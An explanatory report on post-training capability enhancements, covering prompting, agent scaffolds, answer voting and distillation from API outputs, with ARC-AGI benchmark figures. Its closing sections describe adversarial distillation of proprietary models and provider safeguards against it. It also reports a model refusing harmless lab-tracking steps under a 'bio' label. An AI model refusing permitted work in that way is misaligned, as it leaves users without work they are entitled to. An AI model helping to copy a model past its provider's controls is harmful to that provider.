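# Which AI capability enhancements need the model's weights and which work through an API

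## What a model interface can expose

A large language model is a program that continues text. It consists of an architecture, which is the fixed order of its calculations, and weights, which are billions of numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run and change the model. Most users of the strongest models don't have a copy, so they send text to the company that built the model and receive text back. They often do this through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another.

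A user can improve a model after its main training by writing a clearer prompt, connecting it to a search engine, generating a hundred answers and keeping the best one, or training it a little further on examples of the task. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that capability gains increasingly come from work after the initial training. Some of this work requires only sending text to the model and receiving text back, while the rest requires reading or altering the numbers inside it. The access a technique needs depends on where in the model's calculation it has to act, so it helps to follow one prompt all the way through.

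### From prompt to token

Suppose a user sends the words "The capital of France is". Software first splits the text into tokens, the units the model processes. A short, common word is usually one token, while a longer one may be split into several. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might become "com", "put" and "ation". With text access, the least that any interface gives, the user controls the input and sees the output but can't see or control anything in between.

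Each token becomes a long list of numbers, a vector called an embedding, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "is" can take in information from "France". A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. All these intermediate numbers are called activations. They depend on the input, while the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

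An interface could return the activations of any layer. It could also let the user edit them, for example by overwriting a vector in a middle layer or setting part of a layer to zero, and then continue the calculation with the edited values. An interface could allow reading or editing without the other. As Bucknall and Trager point out, a researcher might switch off one component and watch the output change without seeing the values that component held.

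After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the vector at the final position into logits, a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which many APIs let the user set. The result is the next-token distribution. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the distribution to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens it to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Providers treat a temperature of 0 as an instruction to always pick the most likely token.

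An interface can show the probability of every possible next token, the log probabilities of only the most likely ones, or no probabilities. It can also let the user add a number to a chosen token's logit before the softmax, which makes that token more or less likely.

Last, a sampler draws one token from the distribution, say "Paris", and appends it to the input, and the whole calculation repeats for the next token. The sampler is ordinary software outside the network, so changing the sampling rule doesn't change the weights. Withholding the sampler is also a poor way to restrict a model's use, because anyone who holds the weights can supply any missing step themselves. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output, published their chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produces text from the model, but users could find substitute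 code online.

Training runs the same calculation forwards and then works backwards. Say that the correct next token in the toy example was the one with probability 0.24. The loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.41. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight in the model, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. At the logits (with a temperature of 1) the calculation is easy: take each token's probability and subtract 1 for the correct token, which yields 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. The negative number means that a higher logit there would reduce the loss. Backpropagation then carries these values down through the layers, and for that it needs both the weights and the activations from the forward pass. Finally each weight takes a small step against its gradient:

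θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Fine-tuning consists of many such updates on a fairly small dataset. In reinforcement learning, a score for the model's own output takes the place of the correct token.

An interface could return gradients to the user. It could also take the user's data, compute the gradients and update the weights on the provider's machines, and let the user run the updated model without seeing the gradients or weights.

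### What an enhancement is worth

A capability enhancement is any technique that raises a model's performance after its main training, at a small fraction of what that training cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, whose own term is "post-training enhancements", sort them into five types:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something outside itself, such as a calculator or a web browser.
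- Prompting enhancements change the input text, for instance by including a few solved examples.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise many calls to a model, as in an AI agent that plans, acts and keeps notes.
- Solution-choice enhancements generate several candidate answers and select among them.
- Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning.

These types group techniques by what they do, so techniques of the same type can need different kinds of access. Tool use, for example, includes both Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to call a calculator and a search engine, and AutoGPT, an agent program that connected GPT-4 to the internet with prompts and ordinary software. Choosing the most common of fifty answers requires only the model's text output, but choosing with a verifier (a model fine-tuned to grade solutions) also requires training.

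Davidson and colleagues convert performance gains into training compute so that gains on different tests, such as maths and reading, can be compared. They apply an enhancement to a model trained with compute C, measure its new performance, and estimate C′, the training compute an unenhanced model would need to match it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. In one case, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each maths word problem and submitted the one that a verifier rated highest. It beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had no verifier and had taken an estimated 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain is more than 26. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering a question took some 200 times as much compute as before.

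Most of the enhancements in the survey scored above 5, and many scored above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, but fine-tuning the maths model Minerva on carefully cleaned scientific papers cost Google about 10%.

These numbers are uncertain, partly because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took results from other people's papers and looked for cases where a small enhanced model beat a bigger plain one. This method often gives only a lower bound, and any peculiarity of the models involved affects the result. Chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step) has a gain of about 9 on two maths benchmarks, but the largest model in that comparison had too little training for its size, and newer models gave smaller gains. Toolformer's gain ranges from over 20 on maths to nothing on translation. For many agents the ratio is meaningless,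 because a bare language model cannot attempt the task. The models also date from the time of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so "5x" is not a forecast for a model of late 2026. Even for one technique the figure can change with model size, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C), where the improved method needs compute C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C.

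METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, tested a series of agents on 195 tasks in areas such as coding, system administration and question answering. A simple agent succeeded on 5% of them with the raw pretrained GPT-4 and on 30% with the version that OpenAI had released after further training. Adding METR's own prompts, tools and a reward model that picked among eight possible actions at each step brought this to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API, and thought that full access to the weights might give substantially stronger results. The small gain could therefore be due to METR's limited access, to how little outsiders can add once a developer has done its work, or to both.

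Developers themselves kept finding large gains. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates that the move to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some maths and science benchmarks as much as roughly 10 times the training compute would have. The range was wide, from 1 to 100 times. In the Claude models that Epoch AI examined, the extra training and the longer thinking before answering contributed about equally.

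### Access without possession

Structured access, a term Shevlane coined, is a middle option between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model entirely private. The developer controls how people use the system, through technical and often bureaucratic means. The aim is to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends the harm, and to stop users from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 was an early example. The idea rests on the observation that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use, and that a company can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

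An interface can block unauthorised modification and still allow enhancements beyond prompting. Shevlane suggests that a provider could vet a customer's proposed changes and make them without giving the customer direct access to the model. A researcher could also submit an analysis program for the developer to run on the private model, and the developer would return the results. Whether such controls would stop a determined user is a separate question of governance.

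Bucknall and Trager studied what model access outside researchers need for work on AI safety. They drew up a more detailed taxonomy of access, coded 66 papers against it and interviewed 12 researchers. They also recorded what the public APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered on 10 August 2023.

| Kind of access | Main forms | On offer in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Automated prompting; logits or probabilities; choice of sampling method | Prompting and sampling settings from all three; log-probabilities of up to five tokens from OpenAI only |
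| Fine-tuning | Supervised; with the user's own loss function; with reinforcement learning | Supervised only, from OpenAI, for base GPT-3 models |
| Inspecting | Weights; activations; gradients; the residual stream; the user's own calculations on any of these | None |
| Modifying | Weights; activations; the residual stream; the user's own functions inserted into the calculation | None |
| Information about the model | Training data; snapshots from training; families of related models; architecture and size | Model families from OpenAI and Anthropic |

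The taxonomy also applies to enhancement, though the purpose differs. A safety researcher may read activations to understand a model, whereas someone enhancing it cares only whether the output improves. Someone who has the weights, along with the architecture and code to run them, has the access described in the first four rows of the table, but not the training data. The rows are not fully separate, since a user with access to one part of a model can sometimes infer facts about another. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) make this point in *Position Paper*. They also call the existing taxonomies provisional and ask evaluators to test the effect of access style on how well post-training enhancements work.

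For every enhancement, we can ask whether it needs a given kind of access in principle, whether a provider could offer that access without releasing the weights, and whether any provider offers it now.

People often confuse three meanings of "you need the weights for that": the method uses the weights, no provider could offer it through an API, or no provider currently does. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, needs gradients and weight updates, so text access is not enough, but a provider can run it entirely on its own servers. Whether a provider offers it, and for which models, changes over time. In August 2023, OpenAI's fine-tuning service covered only base GPT-3 models. By March 2024, METR had used the service, with technical support from OpenAI, to turn GPT-4 into a reward model.

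## Prompting, tools and agent software through text access

With text access, a user can put anything they can write down into the input, and the output can be an instruction for another program to carry out. A scaffold is the software that writes the prompts, carries out those instructions, keeps records and chooses among outputs. People who test models often call it a harness.

### What a prompt can add

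The simplest enhancement is to put worked examples in the prompt. A company that wants to sort complaints into its own categories can paste in a few complaints with the right category after each, add the new complaint, and let the model continue the pattern. Attention carries information from the examples to the position where the model writes its answer, and the effect ends with the request. Davidson and colleagues estimate that worked examples give a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and less on other benchmarks. The longer prompts also meant that each answer took between 5 and 50 times as much compute.

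Step-by-step reasoning lets a model write down intermediate results and use them later. Every token it writes goes back in as input, so a model multiplying 17 by 24 can write down 340 and 68 and then add them, instead of producing 408 in one pass through its layers. Reasoning models now do this by default, so telling a model to think step by step probably adds less than it used to.

Detailed instructions can even lower performance. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Land, an independent researcher, tried telling the models to identify the objects first, then describe the change, then apply it. The more a prompt prescribed, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles. He thinks the models spent their effort on following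 the template, and that sharing a template also pushed different attempts towards the same wrong answer. He settled on a short prompt with the grids written as comma-separated values. A poor choice of grid format lowered performance by roughly 10%. Land observed these effects during development and did not test them in controlled experiments.

Retrieval software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer questions about private files or events after its training. Some retrieval systems also train the model to use the search results. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, one of these systems had a compute-equivalent gain above 43 on a next-word-prediction dataset and smaller gains on others. Only adding passages to the prompt needs no training, but the gain may be smaller.

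### Tools, loops and memory

A language model needs ordinary software to run a program or open a web page. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software carries it out and pastes the result into the next prompt. An agent repeats this process many times.

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, is a useful example because it consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, and the score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions that takes compared with people. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that writes a Python program to imitate each game. In an invented game, one round of such a loop might go like this:

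1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, the record of earlier moves and the current screen as a grid of numbers.
2. The model returns a program. In this version, pressing "right" moves the blue square one cell.
3. The scaffold runs the program on all the earlier moves and compares its predictions with what happened. The prediction fails at move 12, where the square stopped at a wall.
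4. The scaffold adds the failure to the prompt and calls the model again. The model writes a new version in which walls block movement.
5. Once the program reproduces the whole record, the agent uses it to search for moves that reach the goal. The scaffold plays those moves, adds the new screens to the record and starts again.

The model reads and writes text, while the scaffold runs the code and makes the moves. Strong models can write much of the agent software themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, describes how GPT-6 Astra played a maze game with guards when it could run its own code. The model began with a pathfinding program, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against the game.

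The record in the prompt grows with every step, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold eventually has to leave something out. It can drop the oldest steps, replace them with a summary, or have the model write notes for itself.

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, measured how dropping old steps from an agent's history affects its accuracy. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, received a fact early in a task and needed it much later to choose among ten options. It chose correctly in all 200 trials with the full history, and every time when the scaffold dropped the early steps but let it look the fact up again. When it had no way to look the fact up, it chose correctly in 15 of 200 trials, which is close to chance. An agent can therefore drop the contents of a file it can reopen, but it loses any conclusion it worked out along the way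 unless the scaffold saves it.

Notes saved to a file can outlast a session, but they help only if the scaffold retrieves the right one. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested agents that returned to tasks they had seen before. One agent had stored a written rule for every task, but its scaffold showed the model only six stored entries at a time and picked them before the task was known. As a result, the model received the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns. Another agent, openclaw, never moved anything into its long-term memory.

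### Choosing among several answers

Because a model samples its output, the same prompt can produce different answers, and the user can ask several times. Majority voting keeps the most common answer. Take a yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly with probability 0.6, and assume that errors are independent, so that one wrong answer makes the next no more likely to be wrong. A majority of five is right when three, four or five of the answers are right:

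10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

If the probability is 0.4 instead, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. Voting can work at a lower probability when a question has many possible answers, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and uses a checker to pick one. If each answer independently has a 0.2 probability of being right, the probability that ten answers are all wrong is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A perfect checker would then find a right answer about 89% of the time, compared with 20% for a single answer.

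In practice, errors are correlated across tries. Every try uses the same weights and prompt, so a model that gets a question wrong once will tend to get it wrong again. Suppose the 0.6 in the voting example is an average, and the model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A vote of five raises accuracy to 99% on the easy half but lowers it to 16% on the hard half, so the overall score falls from 60% to 58%. Best-of-n has the same problem. If the success rate is 0.2 because the model always solves one question in five and never solves the others, ten tries still solve only 20% of the questions.

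Checkers make mistakes too. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and a second model that grades answers may miss the same errors the first one makes. Suppose each try has a 20% chance of being right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also one in ten wrong ones. If the user picks at random from the accepted answers, ten tries succeed about 69% of the time, compared with 89% for a perfect checker, and more tries can't raise the rate above about 71%.

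Voting can still help a lot when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. For the maths model Minerva, Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain above 67 from cleaner training data, and above 2,000 with voting over many solutions as well. Voting used more than 64 times as much compute per question. An interface that returns log-probabilities would also let the user give more weight to answers to which the model assigned higher probability.

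### A scaffold that calls three models

To make errors less alike, Land's system collects up to 29 candidate answers for each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, using several kinds of prompt. Some calls present the grids as text, others present them as a slightly distorted picture, and others ask for a program that turns one grid into the other. Three more calls to GPT-5.2 then judge the candidates. Each call receives all the candidates with their reasoning and picks the two it rates most likely to be correct, since the benchmark allows two guesses.

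The system solved 77% of the 167 test grids in the public puzzle set, and at least one candidate was correct on 86%. The judges chose the correct answer seven more times than a vote among the same candidates would have. In one case, twelve candidates agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another, and the judges picked the only correct candidate. They also passed over a correct candidate 17 times. Correlated errors also hurt the results. The system stops early when its first eight candidates agree, and on one puzzle all of the models made the same simplifying assumption and were wrong.

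ARC Prize ran the system on puzzles that are not public and announced the result in February 2026. Land's paper lists these scores from the leaderboard at that time:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting (called by Land's system) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (called by Land's system) | 37.6% | $2.40 |
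| GPT-5.2 Pro (not called) | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| A scaffold by the company Poetiq around Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |

The scaffold scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2, the strongest of the models it calls that appear in the table, at about 20 times the price. The result comes from a single run, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The same system scored 76.1% on the public set for $19.69 per task, so part of the cost may be avoidable, though Land had tuned it on those puzzles.

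Poetiq instead used what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls a refinement loop, in which the software repeatedly improves a candidate program for each puzzle in response to feedback. Poetiq's self-reported score with GPT-5.2 was 75% at under $8 per task, without any training specific to that model, according to The Decoder. Land keeps his candidates independent because he found that asking a model to build on an earlier attempt narrowed the range of ideas, but he never compared the two approaches at equal cost. Poetiq's score suggests that refinement can work well if the feedback is good. The advantage of a particular scaffold may be short-lived. Land notes that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and he expects it to shrink further as models improve.

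### When the provider's interface matters

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on non-public ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses that handle a game's history differently. The Standard harness works the same way for every provider. It sends the model the earlier screens and the model's own visible replies, in which it can leave notes, and drops the oldest turns when the history gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness uses features of OpenAI's API to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form the user can't read, and to replace old turns with a summary, which is called compaction.

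| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, with cost of the run | Provider Adapter, with cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same weights. It scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights this comparison. The Adapter runs were also cheaper, using 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved.

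OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already reported that the same two features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and cut its output tokens to a sixth. According to OpenAI, without its earlier reasoning the model had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was recommending its own API, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra is consistent with it.

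Part of this gain depends on the provider, because a user can write software that summarises old turns but can't save and resend reasoning that the API never reveals. The size of that part depends on what else the scaffold does. Lencevicius tested the differences between the two harnesses separately, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games where the harnesses scored 63 points apart. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 43% of the gap. Adding one sentence that invited the model to repeat anything worth remembering raised this to 86%. Without that sentence, replaying the hidden reasoning accounted for the remaining 57%.

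So the replay seems to serve much the same purpose as good notes. If this holds for other models, a user with only text access could recover most of the gain. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one model with a single run per game in each configuration. Astra may also depend more on its hidden reasoning than Gemini does.

Other teams got large gains from their own scaffolds. NVIDIA reports that its AVO agent, which has a persistent memory and a supervisor program that steps in when progress stalls, completed all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5 and scored 100%. ARC Prize had measured the model at about 30% with high reasoning effort. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the two tests used different reasoning settings and very different set-ups. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached 50.2% on the public games with a memory store and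 instructions to keep an executable model of each game. OpenAI reports that the model scored 0.4% on the benchmark with the official harness.

Scores on public games should be treated with some caution because developers can study the games while building the harness. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Letting the model write the harness doesn't reliably solve this. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models built a harness, played five games through it and revised the code twice. Results across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and revisions did not reliably carry over to new games. Keeping the version that scored best on the five practice games raised the gain on other games to 4.5 points. Methods that search automatically for better prompts or programs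 therefore also need separate test tasks.

### The limits of text access

The cost of an agent grows faster than the number of steps, because each call processes the history again. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to the software developer Simon Willison. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens at every step and resends everything sends about 5 million input tokens over 100 steps, which costs $50 before any discount. Providers give discounts when the start of a prompt stays the same, because they can reuse (cache) earlier calculations. For GPT-6 Luna, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. Dropping old turns from the history can therefore cost more than keeping them, because it keeps changing the start of the prompt. When Lencevicius's scaffold did this with Luna, it used 10 to 16% fewer tokens but cost 2.9 to 4 times as much.

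A provider also limits how many requests a customer can send, and its servers sometimes fail. Only 2,216 of Land's 14,106 attempts to call GPT-5.2 in the public run succeeded, and the rest hit rate limits, timeouts or server errors. ARC Prize sometimes leaves a model's higher reasoning settings out of its results because the API times out too often. These limits and failures affect a method that needs 29 candidates per question more than one that needs a single answer.

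Some API features can be unavailable under certain data-retention settings. To keep its puzzles secret, ARC Prize used a mode in which OpenAI retains no data, and that mode disabled tool calls. GPT-5.2 could no longer run its code, see the errors and try again, so Land's system had to request finished programs instead. Land thinks this lowered the score.

Refusals can interrupt harmless work. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, refused at least one step in 1.1 to 1.6% of Lencevicius's multi-turn trials. Nearly all of those trials involved a fictional system for tracking laboratory samples, and the model's refusals carried the label "bio". The rate is low, but a model can refuse at many points in a long agent run, and one refusal at the wrong step can end the task.

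Hidden reasoning makes failures harder to diagnose. A user who sees only a short reply may not be able to tell whether a wrong answer came from a misread screen or a bad plan, which need different fixes to the scaffold. The user can ask the model to explain its answer in the visible reply, but that explanation is new output and may not match the reasoning that led to the answer.

Prompting does not change the model's weights, so every new request starts from the same model. Users can keep an improved scaffold and save notes on their own disk, but whatever the agent has learned has to go back into the prompt each time, where it takes up space and costs money.

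## Training another model on sampled outputs

A user can also train a second model on answers collected through text access. The second model stores what it learns in its weights, so the user doesn't have to repeat it in every prompt. In this process, which developers call distillation, one model (the teacher) writes the examples and another (the student) trains on them. Distillation requires only text from the teacher, but someone must be able to update the student's weights. Usually the user can do so because they hold a copy of the student, though some companies offer distillation tools to business customers, including OpenAI, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

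### How the teacher's text reaches the student's weights

Take a company that wants a small model to solve maths problems and can reach a strong model through an API. It would go through four steps:

1. The company chooses prompts, say 10,000 problems with known answers. As CNAS points out, a developer can target specific skills through what it asks and how often.
2. It sends each problem to the teacher four times and stores the 40,000 replies. If the provider bills an average of 5,000 output tokens per reply, this costs $10,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price.
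3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and throws out the wrong replies. A teacher that is right 60% of the time leaves about 24,000 of them. If its errors were independent, about 97% of the problems would keep at least one correct reply.
4. The company fine-tunes the student on the problems and the replies that remain.

The fourth step is ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's reply in the place of the correct text. For prompts xᵢ and replies yᵢ, training lowers the loss

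L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the student's weights and t counts the tokens of a reply. The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens, as *SODA* (2026) specifies in its description of the method, which researchers call sequence-level distillation. Backpropagation runs through the student alone. The teacher's logits, activations and gradients appear nowhere in the formula.

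A reply does hide something. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, the reply contains only the token that the sampler drew. Over many replies the proportions come through, because the average loss for a prompt approaches

H(p_teacher) + KL(p_teacher ‖ p_θ)

The first term, the entropy, measures how varied the teacher's replies are, and the student can't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the student's distribution matches the teacher's. A student large enough to represent the teacher's behaviour could therefore copy it from text alone, given unlimited replies. If the interface also returns probabilities, the student can learn more from each token. Lu's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a method that uses these probabilities.

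After filtering, the student imitates only the teacher's successes, so on similar problems it can sometimes do better than the teacher on a single try. But checking only the final result lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* reports on a contest in which some 4,000 teams fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles. The strongest teams checked the reasoning in their training examples and repaired or rejected faulty examples. Their examples came from purpose-built solver programs rather than a teacher model, but the same checks should also help with a teacher's outputs.

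The student's final abilities also depend on its starting abilities. A few thousand examples can teach a model to use what it already knows in a new way, but they can't replace the trillions of tokens from which the teacher learned its facts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the developer obtains and how much compute it has for training. A developer with enough of both could teach a weak student a great deal, but at some point this is no longer a cheap enhancement and amounts to training a new model.

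### Alpaca and the limits of imitation

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

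In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on increasing amounts of ChatGPT's output to test how much ability this kind of training transfers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except where the training examples closely resembled the test. The models had copied ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, which impress readers who don't check the facts. Starting from a larger base model improved the results, but adding more imitation data barely helped.

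A student model can sound like its teacher in a chat and still lack most of the teacher's knowledge. Any result based on which answers people or models prefer could therefore overstate how much the student has learned.

### What reasoning traces changed

These early datasets contained mostly finished answers. A reasoning model also writes out its working, called a trace. If a problem takes thirty steps to solve, a student model that sees only the answer has to learn to do all thirty at once. The trace breaks the solution into steps that the student may already be able to do. It also includes examples of useful habits, such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working.

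Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed that a student model might need only 1,000 reasoning traces. They picked 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and collected the traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API showed its reasoning at the time. Fine-tuning the student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, rose from 27% to 50%. Software that added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking too early raised the score to 57%, a gain of only two more problems.

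Training on all 59,000 examples gave about the same scores as training on the chosen 1,000 but used more than 50 times the compute, and 1,000 examples chosen at random did worse. Only about half of Gemini's answers in the chosen set were correct, so the student seems to have learned mainly how to work through a problem. The team suspected that Qwen's original training had already included a lot of reasoning and that the examples brought out that ability. If so, the same 1,000 traces would improve a weaker base model much less.

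DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with far more data. In January 2025 it published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, and of six smaller models it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces. Although DeepSeek had R1's weights, it trained the smaller models only on this text and did not use reinforcement learning on them.

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) also compares this with giving a small model reinforcement learning directly. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for over 10,000 steps on maths, coding and science problems, and set it beside the student of the same size that had learned from R1's text:

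| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned on R1's text | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the small model already writes occasionally, while the teacher's traces contain reasoning that the small model would hardly ever produce by itself. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, though, so it applies only to someone who can already get a stronger model's traces. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

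The six students also show how much the base model matters, since they all trained on the same data. On AIME 2024, the Qwen students scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. A 70-billion-parameter student based on Meta's Llama scored 70.0%, slightly below the largest Qwen student, which is less than half its size. The base model's training before distillation apparently mattered as much as its size.

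### Learning from the student's own mistakes

In sequence-level distillation, the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote. When it later answers a question, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose that each token has a 1% chance of being one the teacher would never write. Only 13% of 200-token replies would then contain no such token, and the training examples rarely show how to recover from one. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) lists this mismatch between training and use as the standard weakness of the method.

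On-policy training avoids the problem by letting the student write answers and then correcting those. The simplest way to do this with text access is to ask the teacher to grade every answer, but that means paying for new requests all through training. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replace the teacher's grades with those of a third model, the discriminator, which learns to tell the teacher's replies from the student's. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), works as follows:

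1. The student first trains on the teacher's stored replies in the usual way, while the discriminator learns to score those replies above the student's. If D is the score, the discriminator's probability of picking the teacher's reply correctly is σ(D_teacher − D_student), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73.
2. The student then writes several new answers to a prompt, and the discriminator scores them. Say that four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6.
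3. Training compares each score with the group's average of 0.4. It makes the second and fourth answers more likely and the other two less likely.
4. The discriminator trains again on the improved student's answers, and the loop repeats.

The developer never has to send the student's answers to the teacher and can collect the teacher's replies beforehand. They need trainable weights for both the student and the discriminator.

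GAD consistently beat sequence-level distillation in the team's tests. A Qwen2.5 student with 14 billion parameters performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. However, GPT-4o graded the answers, and throughout training the discriminator had rewarded the student for being hard to tell from GPT-5-Chat. Imitation also looked good on similar measures in 2023. The result is good evidence that the student's answers resemble the teacher's, but weaker evidence that it matches the teacher's knowledge or reasoning.

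### What a student loses when reasoning stays hidden

Developers of most strong proprietary models now hide the models' exact reasoning from users, partly to stop other developers from training on it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of 20 November 2026, describes an internal study in which every training run started from the same pretrained student model. The study measured how much more cyber capability the student gained from the teacher model's exact reasoning traces than from what users normally see. Users normally see final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the model's exchanges with its tools.

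The training material came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish press account. The student with the exact traces usually did better after supervised fine-tuning. After both students had further training, it led only at the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning and reports that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", meaning when the models could use more computing to answer. The two accounts are compatible, but the second makes it sound as if the lead held at several budgets rather than only the largest.

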